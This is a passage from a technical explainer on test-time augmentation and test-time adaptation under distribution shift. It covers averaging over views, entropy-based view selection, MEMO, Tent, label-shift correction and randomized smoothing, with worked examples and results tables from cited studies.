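For sentiment, the combination beat either model alone by at least five points, so the two models contribute different knowledge. For toxicity, classifying the input directly with the language model would have been more accurate and taken less compute. A stronger language model might write better paraphrases, but it would probably also be a better classifier, so a developer should also test it in that role.

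Whether in-context rewriting works by making texts resemble the training data is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues used a text-embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers, to compare the average embedding of the film reviews with that of the Amazon reviews. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, rose only from 0.33 to 0.34 after rewriting. The rewrites may instead help, for example, by replacing unusual phrases or making BERT's errors vary between views. Average embeddings could also miss small wording changes that matter to BERT.

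### When the rewrite changes the meaning

Unlike mirroring a photo of a dog, rewriting a text with a language model can change its correct label. The in-context instruction includes changing details of the text if necessary. The model might rewrite the negative review "The ending almost saves it" as "Great ending, worth watching", which is positive.

Averaging gives little protection here, because one language model writes all four rewrites and may make the same change in each. Suppose BERT gives an abusive comment a 90% probability of being toxic, but the language model tones it down in every rewrite, so that each rewrite gets 35%. The original has only a fifth of the weight, so the average is 46% and the comment is wrongly classified as harmless.

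The results for individual classes are consistent with this kind of softening but don't prove it. On the unfamiliar toxicity sets combined, O'Brien and colleagues found that in-context rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments. For sentiment, it corrected many more errors than it introduced on positive and neutral texts but introduced slightly more than it corrected on negative ones. To find out whether changes in meaning caused this pattern, people would have to label a sample of the rewrites without seeing the originals.

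Diffusion models can also invent details in pictures, as Gao and colleagues' model did when they ran a clean photograph of a peacock through it. Invented feathers are harmless when the task is to recognise a peacock, but they could decide the answer when two similar birds must be told apart. The model fills gaps with whatever was common in its training images and cannot recover what the camera failed to record.

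## Large shifts, lost information and changed labels

A badly blurred photograph of a house number can look the same whether the digit is a 3 or an 8. Suppose 60% of the photographs with a particular smudge show an 8 and 40% show a 3. The best guess is 8, which is right 60% of the time. Mirroring, cropping or sharpening the smudge can't raise that figure, because every view comes from the same pixels.

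Test-time augmentation can fail to correct errors for five reasons. The input may have lost the evidence needed to classify it, the model may fail on most of the views, or every view may contain the same misleading cue. The class frequencies or the labelling rule may have changed since training, or the correct class may be missing from the model's outputs. These problems have different remedies, but making more views with the same augmentation policy helps with none of them.

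### Evidence that the shift destroyed

Call the shifted input *z*. A policy may involve random choices, such as where to crop, but these don't depend on the true label. For a given *z*, the chance that the final prediction ŷ is right is therefore

$$\Pr(\hat y=y\mid z)=\sum_k \Pr(\hat y=k\mid z)\,p(k\mid z)\;\le\;\max_k p(k\mid z),$$

where *p*(*k* | *z*) is the true probability of class *k* given that input. The limit applies to any number of views and any way of combining them. It also applies if a diffusion model or a language model rewrites the input first. A second photograph of the house number could overcome it, because that would be new evidence.

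The true probabilities are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell how close a model is to this limit. *ImageNet-Hard* inspected the ImageNet photographs that every one of its ImageNet-trained networks misclassified at all 324 combinations of zoom and position. Some were too dark, blurred, noisy or obstructed to classify. The paper also notes that cropping had removed the main object from some ImageNet-C pictures before the corruption was applied.

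Adding plausible detail does not restore information an image has lost. The paper's own test set, also called ImageNet-Hard, contains 10,980 images that CLIP misclassified at all 324 settings. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers enlarged these images with GigaGAN, an image generator that fills in fine detail, and then shrank them to each classifier's input size.

But a model can misclassify every view of an image that still contains the evidence needed to classify it. ViT-B/32, a smaller network trained on ImageNet, classified 18.52% of the same test set correctly, using images of the same size as CLIP's. Some of these successes may reflect noisy labels, since the paper estimates that 14.7% of its source labels are noisy. Asking people to classify the shifted images is a more direct check, because if they can, the images still contain the evidence.

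### Photographs that a network gets wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) estimates that people correctly classify about 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, while ordinary networks do very badly on them.

The researchers chose photographs that networks misclassify. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if the networks classified any crop correctly or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. The researchers kept 80 of these after limiting repeated types of error and checking pictures by hand. The whole set has 7,500 images.

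The filter therefore removed the pictures on which averaging over crops was most likely to help a ResNet-50. The network fails on nearly all the remaining pictures because they were selected this way, so its error rate on them is not an estimate of how often it fails on ordinary photographs. The errors do carry over to other networks, and DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets only about 2% right.

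Zhang and colleagues measured plain averaging over AugMix views on these images:

| Network | Error, single prediction | Error, averaged | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 100.0% | 98.4% | 2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 96.1% | 93.5% | 3% |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 91.9% | 89.5% | 3% |
| ResNeXt-101, standard training | 90.0% | 83.2% | 8% |
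| RVT*-small | 73.9% | 68.9% | 7% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on web images | 54.9% | 49.1% | 11% |

The standard ResNet-50 got every image wrong before averaging, so its gain of 1.6 points is the share of those errors that averaging corrected. Random guessing among the 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time.

Pretraining on billions of Instagram images lowered ResNeXt-101's error by 35.1 points, about five times as much as averaging did. Averaging then removed a larger share of the remaining errors than it had without this pretraining. This fits the idea that a shift must be partly known for averaging to help, because a model that classifies more of the images correctly probably also classifies more of their augmented views correctly. The pattern isn't exact, since RVT*-small is more accurate than the standard ResNeXt-101 but gained slightly less from averaging. Updating the weights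 with MEMO beat averaging for two of the six networks and did worse for the other four.

### One good view among many bad ones

The zoom experiments in *ImageNet-Hard* show how far averaging can fall short of the best available view. These are accuracies on ImageNet-A:

| Network | Single crop | Average of ten crops | Average of zoomed-in views | Best of 36 views, chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
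| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 1.00% | 6.23% | 55.68% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 9.67% | 14.29% | 68.43% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 76.83% | 68.16% | 97.16% |

ResNet-50 gives the right answer on at least one of the 36 views for more than half of the pictures. Some of these successes are luck, since 36 different guesses among 200 classes would include the right one 18% of the time. For the rest, one correct view usually can't outweigh the many wrong ones. Ten ordinary crops barely help ResNet-50, as expected from how Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the pictures.

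A single well-chosen view can give higher accuracy than averaging several views. Objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the centre, and enlarging each picture and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%, more than twice its accuracy when predictions were averaged over zoomed-in views. But choosing this crop in advance requires knowing where the objects usually are in the new photographs.

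The same policy can also help one model and harm another. Averaging over zoomed-in views lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about three points, possibly because tight crops remove background the model uses for context. The policy's effect also depends on the shift. On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, zoomed-in views lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 22.91% to 17.80%, since some drawings are recognisable only as a whole.

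Averaging can fail even when views disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Averaging partly cancels such errors, but the result is still wrong unless "alligator" gets more support than any wrong class.

### How the gain changes with severity

Artificial corruptions make it possible to increase the size of a shift while keeping its type the same. Averaging the CIFAR-10-C error rates that Zhang and colleagues list over all 15 corruptions gives these figures for their ResNet-26:

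| Severity | Error, single prediction | Error, averaged | Reduction in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 | 18% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 15.1% | 2.9 | 16% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 18.5% | 3.0 | 14% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 23.1% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 2.3 | 7% |

The reduction in points changes little, but the errors more than double, so averaging removes a shrinking share of them. The overall figures hide large differences between corruptions:

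| Corruption | Severity 1 | Change in errors | Severity 5 | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 16.4% → 12.5% | −24% | 28.3% → 21.7% | −23% |
| Snow | 13.9% → 11.0% | −21% | 24.1% → 21.4% | −11% |
| Pixelation | 12.0% → 9.2% | −23% | 43.7% → 43.2% | −1% |
| Defocus blur | 9.2% → 7.3% | −21% | 24.1% → 28.3% | +17% |

At severity 1, the lowest, averaging removes between a fifth and a quarter of the errors in all four cases, about the same as on clean images. At severity 5, the highest, it helps just as much on JPEG compression, barely helps on pixelation, and increases errors on defocus blur. Averaging also helps on motion blur, zoom blur and low contrast at severity 1 but increases errors on them at severity 5.

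These results suggest that there is no single size of shift beyond which averaging stops helping. Snow and defocus blur both caused an error rate of 24.1% at severity 5, but averaging lowered the error rate on snow by 2.7 points and raised it on defocus blur by 4.2 points.

Heavy pixelation erases fine detail, which may explain part of the result on pixelated images. The network may also handle the augmented views badly, and the error rates aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

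Test-time adaptation, by contrast, helps more when corruption is more severe. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), adaptation methods raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5 to 6 points at severities 1 and 2, and by 19 to 21 points at severities 4 and 5. A likely reason is that these methods use many corrupted images to correct a problem the images share, while averaging uses only one image at a time. The starting networks may differ, so these gains are not directly comparable with those above.

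### Cues that every view keeps

Networks can associate a class with its usual background. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and reported that classifiers link snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

Consider a squirrel in the snow. Suppose that the animal raises the logit for "squirrel" above the logit for "shovel" by an amount that varies between views and averages 1.0, while the snow raises "shovel" by 1.5 in every view. With logit averaging, the final difference is

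$$1.0-1.5=-0.5,$$

so "shovel" wins however many views the policy makes. A few views on which the squirrel contributes more than 1.5 will be right, but they can't change the average. If a tight crop reduces the effect of the snow from 1.5 to 0.4, and the squirrel's contribution stays at 1.0, the difference becomes +0.6 and the prediction is correct. To fix this error, a policy has to change the cue itself.

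Removing the background can also cause errors. In *ImageNet-Hard*, ResNet-50 recognised a picture of an axolotl (a kind of salamander) even after the researchers had masked the animal, and it misclassified a goose and a parachute once they had removed the backgrounds. The background helps when objects appear in their usual surroundings, so a policy designed for squirrels in the snow may worsen predictions on more ordinary pictures.

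### New class frequencies

Suppose that label shift changes the class frequencies from *p*(*y*) to *p*′(*y*). By Bayes' rule, the new probability of class *y* is proportional to *p*(*x* | *y*)*p*′(*y*). Since *p*(*x* | *y*) is itself proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*(*y*), this gives

$$p'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose a bird-identification app was trained on equal numbers of swallows and starlings, and it scores one photograph 0.7 for swallow and 0.3 for starling. In winter, 5% of the birds that users photograph are swallows and the rest are starlings. The corrected scores are 0.7 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.07 for swallow and 0.3 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.57 for starling. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 11% and 89%, so the best answer changes from swallow to starling.

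Averaging over views can't make this correction, because the average depends only on the model, the policy and the photograph, not on the new frequencies *p*′(*y*). The same photograph gives the same average in July and in January, although the right probabilities differ. If every view gives swallow a probability of 0.7, the average is also 0.7, however many views are used.

One can estimate the new frequencies from a collection of inputs instead. Suppose tests on labelled summer photographs showed that the app labels 90% of swallows and 20% of starlings as swallows. If it labels 23.5% of winter photographs as swallows, and *q* is the true share, then

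$$0.9\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.235,$$

which gives *q* = 0.05. This works without winter labels, but only if the app's error rates for each species haven't changed. Averaging over views could still make the app more accurate on each species, which is separate from correcting the frequencies.

A change in the labelling rule is harder to correct. Suppose a bank used to call a loan bad when a payment was 90 days late and now does so after 30 days. If 80 of 1,000 borrowers fall between the two limits, a model that reproduces the old rule perfectly gets all 80 wrong. Averaging could make a less accurate model follow the old rule more closely, but correcting these errors requires labels that follow the new one.

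### Tables turned into pictures

Loza, Grijalva and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts*, tested image transformations on tabular data. They used two datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with built-in distribution shifts:

- *HELOC* has 38 features about people with a home equity line of credit, and the task is to predict whether they will repay it. The paper describes the shift as label shift. There are 2,220 training rows and 6,914 shifted test rows.
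- *Voting* has 380 features about people in the United States, and the task is to predict whether they vote. The training data come from outside the South and the shifted test data from Southern states.

Six *encoders* turned each row into an image. Several, including DeepInsight, IGTD and TINTO, give each feature a fixed place and represent its value by brightness. Others draw the binary digits of each value or the differences between features. The researchers trained a separate EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on ImageNet, for each encoder, then applied the augmentation policies to the test images. The paper mentions 25 policies, but its table lists 24, including flips, crops, noise, changes of brightness and contrast, and combinations of these.

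On HELOC, most AUC (also called AUROC) values were between 0.60 and 0.75 on familiar data and about 0.05 to 0.10 lower on shifted data. Combined policies generally held up best. Cropping and solarizing (inverting the bright pixels) were among the worst, and with several encoders their AUC fell close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. On Voting, most values were between 0.80 and 0.90 with or without the shift.

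The abstract claims that test-time augmentation improves performance under shift, but the discussion concludes that it "does not uniformly improve robustness". Neither the text nor the tables give an AUC for the untransformed image alone, the baseline needed to test either claim. The untransformed image appears only as one view in two of the policies. The results compare policies only with one another, so they don't show that any policy beats a single prediction.

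The number of views also confounds the comparison between policies. Nine of the listed policies produce only one transformed view and leave out the original, so with a single encoder they involve no averaging. The combined policies produce as many as 17 views, so part of their advantage may come from averaging, regardless of which transformations they use.

Many image transformations make little sense for tables encoded as images. If one pixel stands for income and the pixel opposite stands for debt, flipping the image swaps the two values, so it describes a different person. Solarizing turns high values into low ones. Loza and colleagues explain the failure of solarizing in a similar way, but their discussion lists flips and rotations among the most reliable transformations. Their results for Voting contradict this, where AUC values for geometric policies range from roughly 0.50 to 0.85.

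HELOC is also a poor test of label shift. AUC depends on how the model ranks positive cases against negative ones, so changing only the number of each leaves it the same apart from sampling error. The drop on HELOC suggests that the borrowers within each class changed too. Chance may have contributed, because the familiar test set has only 278 rows. With that few rows, the standard error of an AUC near 0.68 is at least 0.03, and all the policies were tested on the same rows.

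### Classes missing from the outputs

The label-shift formula divides by *p*(*y*), so it can't handle a class that was absent from training. The model has no output for such a class. Its probabilities for the training classes sum to one on every view, so their average does too, and the prediction is always one of those classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-O, from such cases. It has 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of those classes. For example, it includes pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not an ImageNet class, although triceratops is. Using low confidence to flag unfamiliar images worked barely better than chance with DenseNet-121 on this set.

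Averaging might lower the model's confidence if it predicts different classes for different views, and a system could then pass the image to a person. This would prevent some mistakes, but the model still couldn't name the right class. It would need a new output for that class, which usually requires training on labelled examples. With CLIP, a user can instead add a class by describing it in words, but CLIP must still be able to recognise it.

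### When the size of the change is fixed in advance

An attacker who knows the augmentation policy can look for a small change to the input that misleads the model on most views, so averaging without a formal guarantee is not a dependable defence. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee, but only for a specified kind and size of change (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

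The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Suppose the classifier returns class A on at least a share *p*_A of all possible noisy copies, and returns any other class on at most a share *p*_B. If *p*_A is larger than *p*_B, the vote stays the same for every change to the input with a length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

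Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius *R* is about 0.64.

A classifier with two classes and a straight boundary shows where the formula comes from. If the input lies at a distance *d* from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(*d*/σ). With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.9 therefore means *d* = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and any shorter change leaves the input on the same side. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no other shape of boundary gives a smaller safe distance for the same shares. In practice, the user estimates the shares from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee can be wrong, with a small probability that the user chooses.

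The radius is small compared with most natural shifts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half a brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of ten steps has a length of about 15, more than 20 times the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover noise this large, but the vote may well stay the same, because the radius is calculated for the worst possible direction.

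The method also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. If the vote on the original photograph is wrong, the method guarantees the same wrong answer for every change within the radius.

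## Selecting views by confidence and updating the model

Many of the ImageNet-A pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong after averaging have at least one view that the model classifies correctly. A rule that found those views without labels could correct many of the errors that averaging leaves. Most selection rules rely on the model's confidence. Test-time adaptation methods such as MEMO instead use the views to adjust the model before it predicts.

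### Keeping the low-entropy views

The usual filter computes the entropy of the model's prediction on each view, keeps the views with the lowest entropy and averages only their predictions. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a random crop can remove the content that distinguishes one class from another. The prediction on that crop should then have high entropy, so the filter discards it.

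But a crop without the object may resemble something else. Here are five invented views of a snail on a forest floor:

| Share of the picture shown | Snail | Mushroom | Acorn | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 10%, no snail visible | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

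The plain average gives snail 0.47 and mushroom 0.45, so the prediction is narrowly correct. If the filter keeps the two views with the lowest entropy, snail drops to 0.35 and mushroom rises to 0.59, which makes the prediction wrong. The confidence threshold that Lin and colleagues used for changes of style can also favor views that are confident but wrong.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Confidence filters are common in work on vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP's text for a class might be "a photo of a dog", and the words around the class name are called the prompt. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adjust the prompt separately for every test image:

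1. Make *N* random views of the image.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction and keep the share ρ of views with the lowest values.
3. Average the predictions on the views that remain:

$$\tilde p(y)=\frac{1}{\rho N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[H(p_i)\le\tau]\;p_i(y),$$

where *H*(*p*ᵢ) is the entropy on view *i* and τ is the cutoff that keeps the chosen share.

4. Change the numbers that represent the prompt inside CLIP so that the entropy of this average falls.
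5. Classify the image with the new prompt.

The method needs no labels and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. On test sets with natural distribution shifts, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over a hand-written prompt, and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. The method was about as accurate as prompts tuned on labelled ImageNet images.

*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) measures how much each stage of this kind of method contributes by varying one stage at a time while reusing the same views. On ImageNet-A, selecting views accounted for 18.94 points of accuracy, and the way of combining them accounted for 2.13. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

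The measured gain from selection can exceed the 6.9 points that Shu and colleagues found, because the baselines differ. Shu and colleagues compared their method with a single prediction, whereas Sukumar and Thayasiyam changed only the selection step. Their random crops show as little as 8% of the picture. Averaging over all these crops may well do worse than a single prediction, in which case much of the 18.94-point gain comes from undoing damage the crops caused.

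Later methods mostly change the score or the part of the model that they tune. Zero, which had mixed results on corrupted CIFAR images, skips the gradient step. It starts with 64 views and combines the confident ones at a temperature of zero, so each prediction counts as a single vote. ADTE replaces ordinary entropy with a version that has a separate setting for each class, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam put its benefit at roughly 0.5 points. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes other methods that tune visual prompts, small additions to the attention weights or learnable noise.

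### Why the gradient step adds so little

Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive the gradient for any number of classes. With two classes it becomes simple. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of the first class on view *i*, *z*ᵢ the difference between the two logits, and *p̄* the average over *N* views. Then

$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_i}=-\frac1N\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

The logarithm is positive when the average favours the first class, so lowering the entropy means raising *z*ᵢ on every view. The step pushes each view towards the class that the average favours, even if the margin is small or the class is wrong.

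The factor *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) determines how much each view influences the update. It is 0.25 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p*ᵢ is 0.99. A filter that keeps only the most confident views therefore keeps the ones with the least influence.

The formula describes how the loss pushes each logit, but a real update changes parameters that all the views share, so some logits can move in the opposite direction. With more than two classes, lowering the entropy of the average can even move an outlying view's prediction further from the others.

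Lower entropy also means higher confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) points out that minimising entropy over views can produce overconfident wrong predictions even when the views and the original image agree.

### Errors that a better choice of views could fix

Better selection can only help on an image if at least one view is right. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error *reducible* if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view gives the correct class. In their experiments, between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible.

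They then measured how well entropy separates correct views from wrong ones, using the probability that a random correct view has lower entropy than a random wrong view of the same image. A value of 0.5 means entropy separates them no better than chance.

| Image encoder | All images | Reducible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.788 | 0.503 |
| Convolutional network | 0.738 | 0.501 |

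Entropy looks useful over all images, but it is at chance on the images where a better choice could change the answer.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam split each image's 64 views into two random halves, and used one half to decide whether the error was reducible and the other to test entropy. Using the same views for both could make entropy look bad, because if the average of those views is wrong, the confident ones are probably wrong too. The table shows the results with the split, and leaving it out changed them by no more than 0.003.

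In a test on the same kind of images, choosing views by entropy gave 20.15% accuracy, choosing at random gave 17.17%, and choosing with the true labels gave 84.03%. Entropy therefore achieved only about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random choice. That comparison is somewhat harsh because some of the views chosen with the labels are classified correctly by luck, but a gain of three points over random choice is still small.

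Entropy does not depend on which class the model favours. If the model assigns 0.93 to snail for one view and 0.93 to mushroom for another, the two predictions have the same entropy as long as their other probabilities match. The highest probability and the gap between the top two probabilities have the same limitation.

### Using the size of the crop

The software that makes a crop already has its size, which doesn't depend on the model's response. Sukumar and Thayasiyam rank the views of each image by entropy and by area, then combine the two ranks:

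$$\text{score}_i=(1-\omega)\,r_i^{\text{entropy}}+\omega\,r_i^{\text{area}}.$$

The weight ω sets how much area counts when selecting views. If only area counted, the two best views of the snail would be the whole picture and the 80% crop, and the prediction would be correct.

This combination beat entropy on 14 of 15 datasets and the strongest other score they tested on 11 of 15. But they used labelled images from the same datasets to tune ω and the number of views to keep, while leaving the entropy filter at its published settings. On reducible errors, area separated right views from wrong ones only slightly better than entropy did, at 0.510. Part of the gain may therefore come from keeping a better number of views.

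Whether it helps to prefer large crops also depends on the shift. If the new photographs show small, distant objects, a tight crop may be the best view, as it often is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

### Disagreement as a warning

A system that cannot tell which view is right could still send an image to a person when the views disagree. This can catch some of the errors that averaging leaves. On a reducible error the views must disagree, because at least one is correct, and if all of them were, the average would be too. When no view is correct, the views may still disagree, each giving a different wrong class. If they all give the same wrong class, the error is missed.

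A shift that affects every view in the same way can leave this warning unchanged. Suppose a system flags an image when fewer than 80% of its views agree, and a shift adds 100 errors on which all the views agree (the numbers are invented):

| Out of 1,000 images | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, prediction wrong | 110 | 110 |
| Flagged, prediction right | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged, prediction wrong | 90 | 190 |
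| Not flagged, prediction right | 710 | 610 |

The system flags 200 images in both cases, although its error rate has risen from 20% to 30%. Among the images it doesn't flag, the error rate has risen from 11% to 24%. Strong crops can also make the views disagree about images that the averaged prediction classifies correctly, which would add to the reviewer's work.

### Calibration

Averaging also changes the model's stated confidence. For each class, the average probability is at most the average of the highest probabilities on the views:

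$$\max_y \frac1N\sum_i p_i(y)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\max_y p_i(y).$$

The combined prediction is never more confident than the views are on average, and it is less confident whenever their top classes differ. Lower confidence helps an overconfident model if accuracy does not drop, but it can make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

Medeiros measured this on the small medical images with *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

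$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big| .$$

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in group *b*, and *n* is the total. Averaging lowered the error from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on skin images, but raised it from 0.011 to 0.136 for the small convolutional network on blood cells.

ResNet-18 was probably overconfident before averaging, and its accuracy rose slightly. The small network's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly until averaging lowered its accuracy by almost 15 points. Calibration error doesn't measure the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures whether the small network became overconfident or underconfident.

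Good calibration is also not enough to identify individual errors. A model that is right on 70% of images and assigns 70% confidence to every prediction has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell the right predictions from the wrong ones. Temperature scaling can correct the overall level of confidence, but the temperature is fitted on labelled images and may no longer be suitable after a shift.

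### MEMO: one update for each image

MEMO uses all the views to update all the model's weights. For each test image *x*, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Make random views of *x*. The ImageNet experiments with ResNet-50 use 64 AugMix views.
2. Average the model's predicted probabilities over the views, which gives *p̄*.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, *H*(*p̄*).
4. Take one gradient step to lower that entropy:

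$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta H(\bar p),$$

where θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step.

5. Predict on the original image with the new weights θ′, then restore the old weights before the next image.

The entropy of the average prediction is not the same as the average entropy of the predictions. Suppose one view gives fox 100% and another gives dog 100%. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is 50% for each class, which is the highest entropy possible for two classes. MEMO minimizes the entropy of the average, which favors predictions that are both confident and in agreement across views.

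For most networks with batch normalization, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the stored means and variances to the test image, giving the image a weight of 1/17 and the stored values 16/17. They tested this adjustment by itself, and also with an entropy step that used no extra views. The columns show mean corruption error for ImageNet-C and the error rate in percent for the other two sets:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | RVT*-small, ImageNet-A |
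|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Plain averaging | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Adjusted normalization | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| Adjusted normalization and entropy step, no extra views | 70.4 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |

MEMO beat plain averaging for both networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, plain averaging was slightly better. The main exception was the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on web images, which had an error of 43.2% with MEMO and 49.1% with averaging.

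The source of the gain depends on the network. For the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, adjusting the normalization accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points, and adding the views to the entropy step contributes only 0.5 points. For RVT*-small, the views make a difference of 7.3 points.

Rewarding agreement between the views adds little. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the entropy of each view separately, without rewarding agreement, RVT*-small still scored 41.2 on ImageNet-C and did slightly better than MEMO on ImageNet-A.

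### Why an update can help when averaging hurts

Averaging hurt RVT*-small on ImageNet-C, but MEMO's update, which is based on the same average, helped it. One likely reason is that MEMO makes its final prediction on the original image, so bad views affect that prediction only through the update. A single small step may also change an uncertain prediction without overturning a confident one.

The results for CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity fit this explanation:

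| Corruption | Single prediction | Plain averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4% | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| JPEG compression | 28.3% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Defocus blur | 24.1% | 28.3% | 26.4% |
| Zoom blur | 24.1% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Low contrast | 29.7% | 32.9% | 28.3% |

Where averaging helps, such as on noise and JPEG compression, MEMO makes about as many errors as averaging does. MEMO makes fewer errors than averaging on blur and low contrast, where averaging hurts, but it still does worse than a single prediction on both kinds of blur.

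Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that MEMO's gradient step never improved the prediction averaged over the views in 54 configurations. The step may therefore help mainly by moving the prediction on the original input closer to the average the views already gave.

MEMO took about 0.97 seconds per image with ResNet-50, roughly a quarter longer than plain averaging. With four views instead of 64, it took 0.10 seconds.

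### What a batch of images adds

One foggy photograph gives little information about whether a feature comes from the fog or the scene. Suppose fog raises one of the network's internal signals by 2 units, and the scene can raise or lower it by about 3. A rise of 2 in one photograph could come from either. Across 64 foggy photographs of different scenes, the scenes' effects mostly cancel out and the average rise is close to 2, so the network can subtract the fog's effect.

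Batch methods use this information. One approach recomputes the normalization statistics from a group of test images. A second method, *Tent*, also adjusts the scale and offset of the normalization layers to lower the entropy of the predictions. It can run *online*, carrying its changes forward, or *episodically*, starting again after every batch. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | RVT*-small, ImageNet-A |
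|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics from 256 images | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Tent, episodic, 64 images | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Tent, online, 64 images | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

On ImageNet-C, online Tent lowered ResNet-50's error from 76.7 to 54.4, more than three times MEMO's improvement. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics on test data alone accounted for 15.1 of those 22.3 points. On ImageNet-A, Tent barely changed ResNet-50's error and raised RVT*-small's from 73.9% to 82.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet-A photographs are hard to classify but share no corruption that could be detected from a batch.

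The advantage also depends on the mix of images in a batch. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used Tent to adapt a network separately to each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and compared the directions in which the parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, and one corruption's direction was almost unrelated to some of the others. They cite a strong adaptation method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% with one type of shift at a time to 65.9% with a mixture. Plain averaging treats each image separately, so mixing the test images doesn't affect it.

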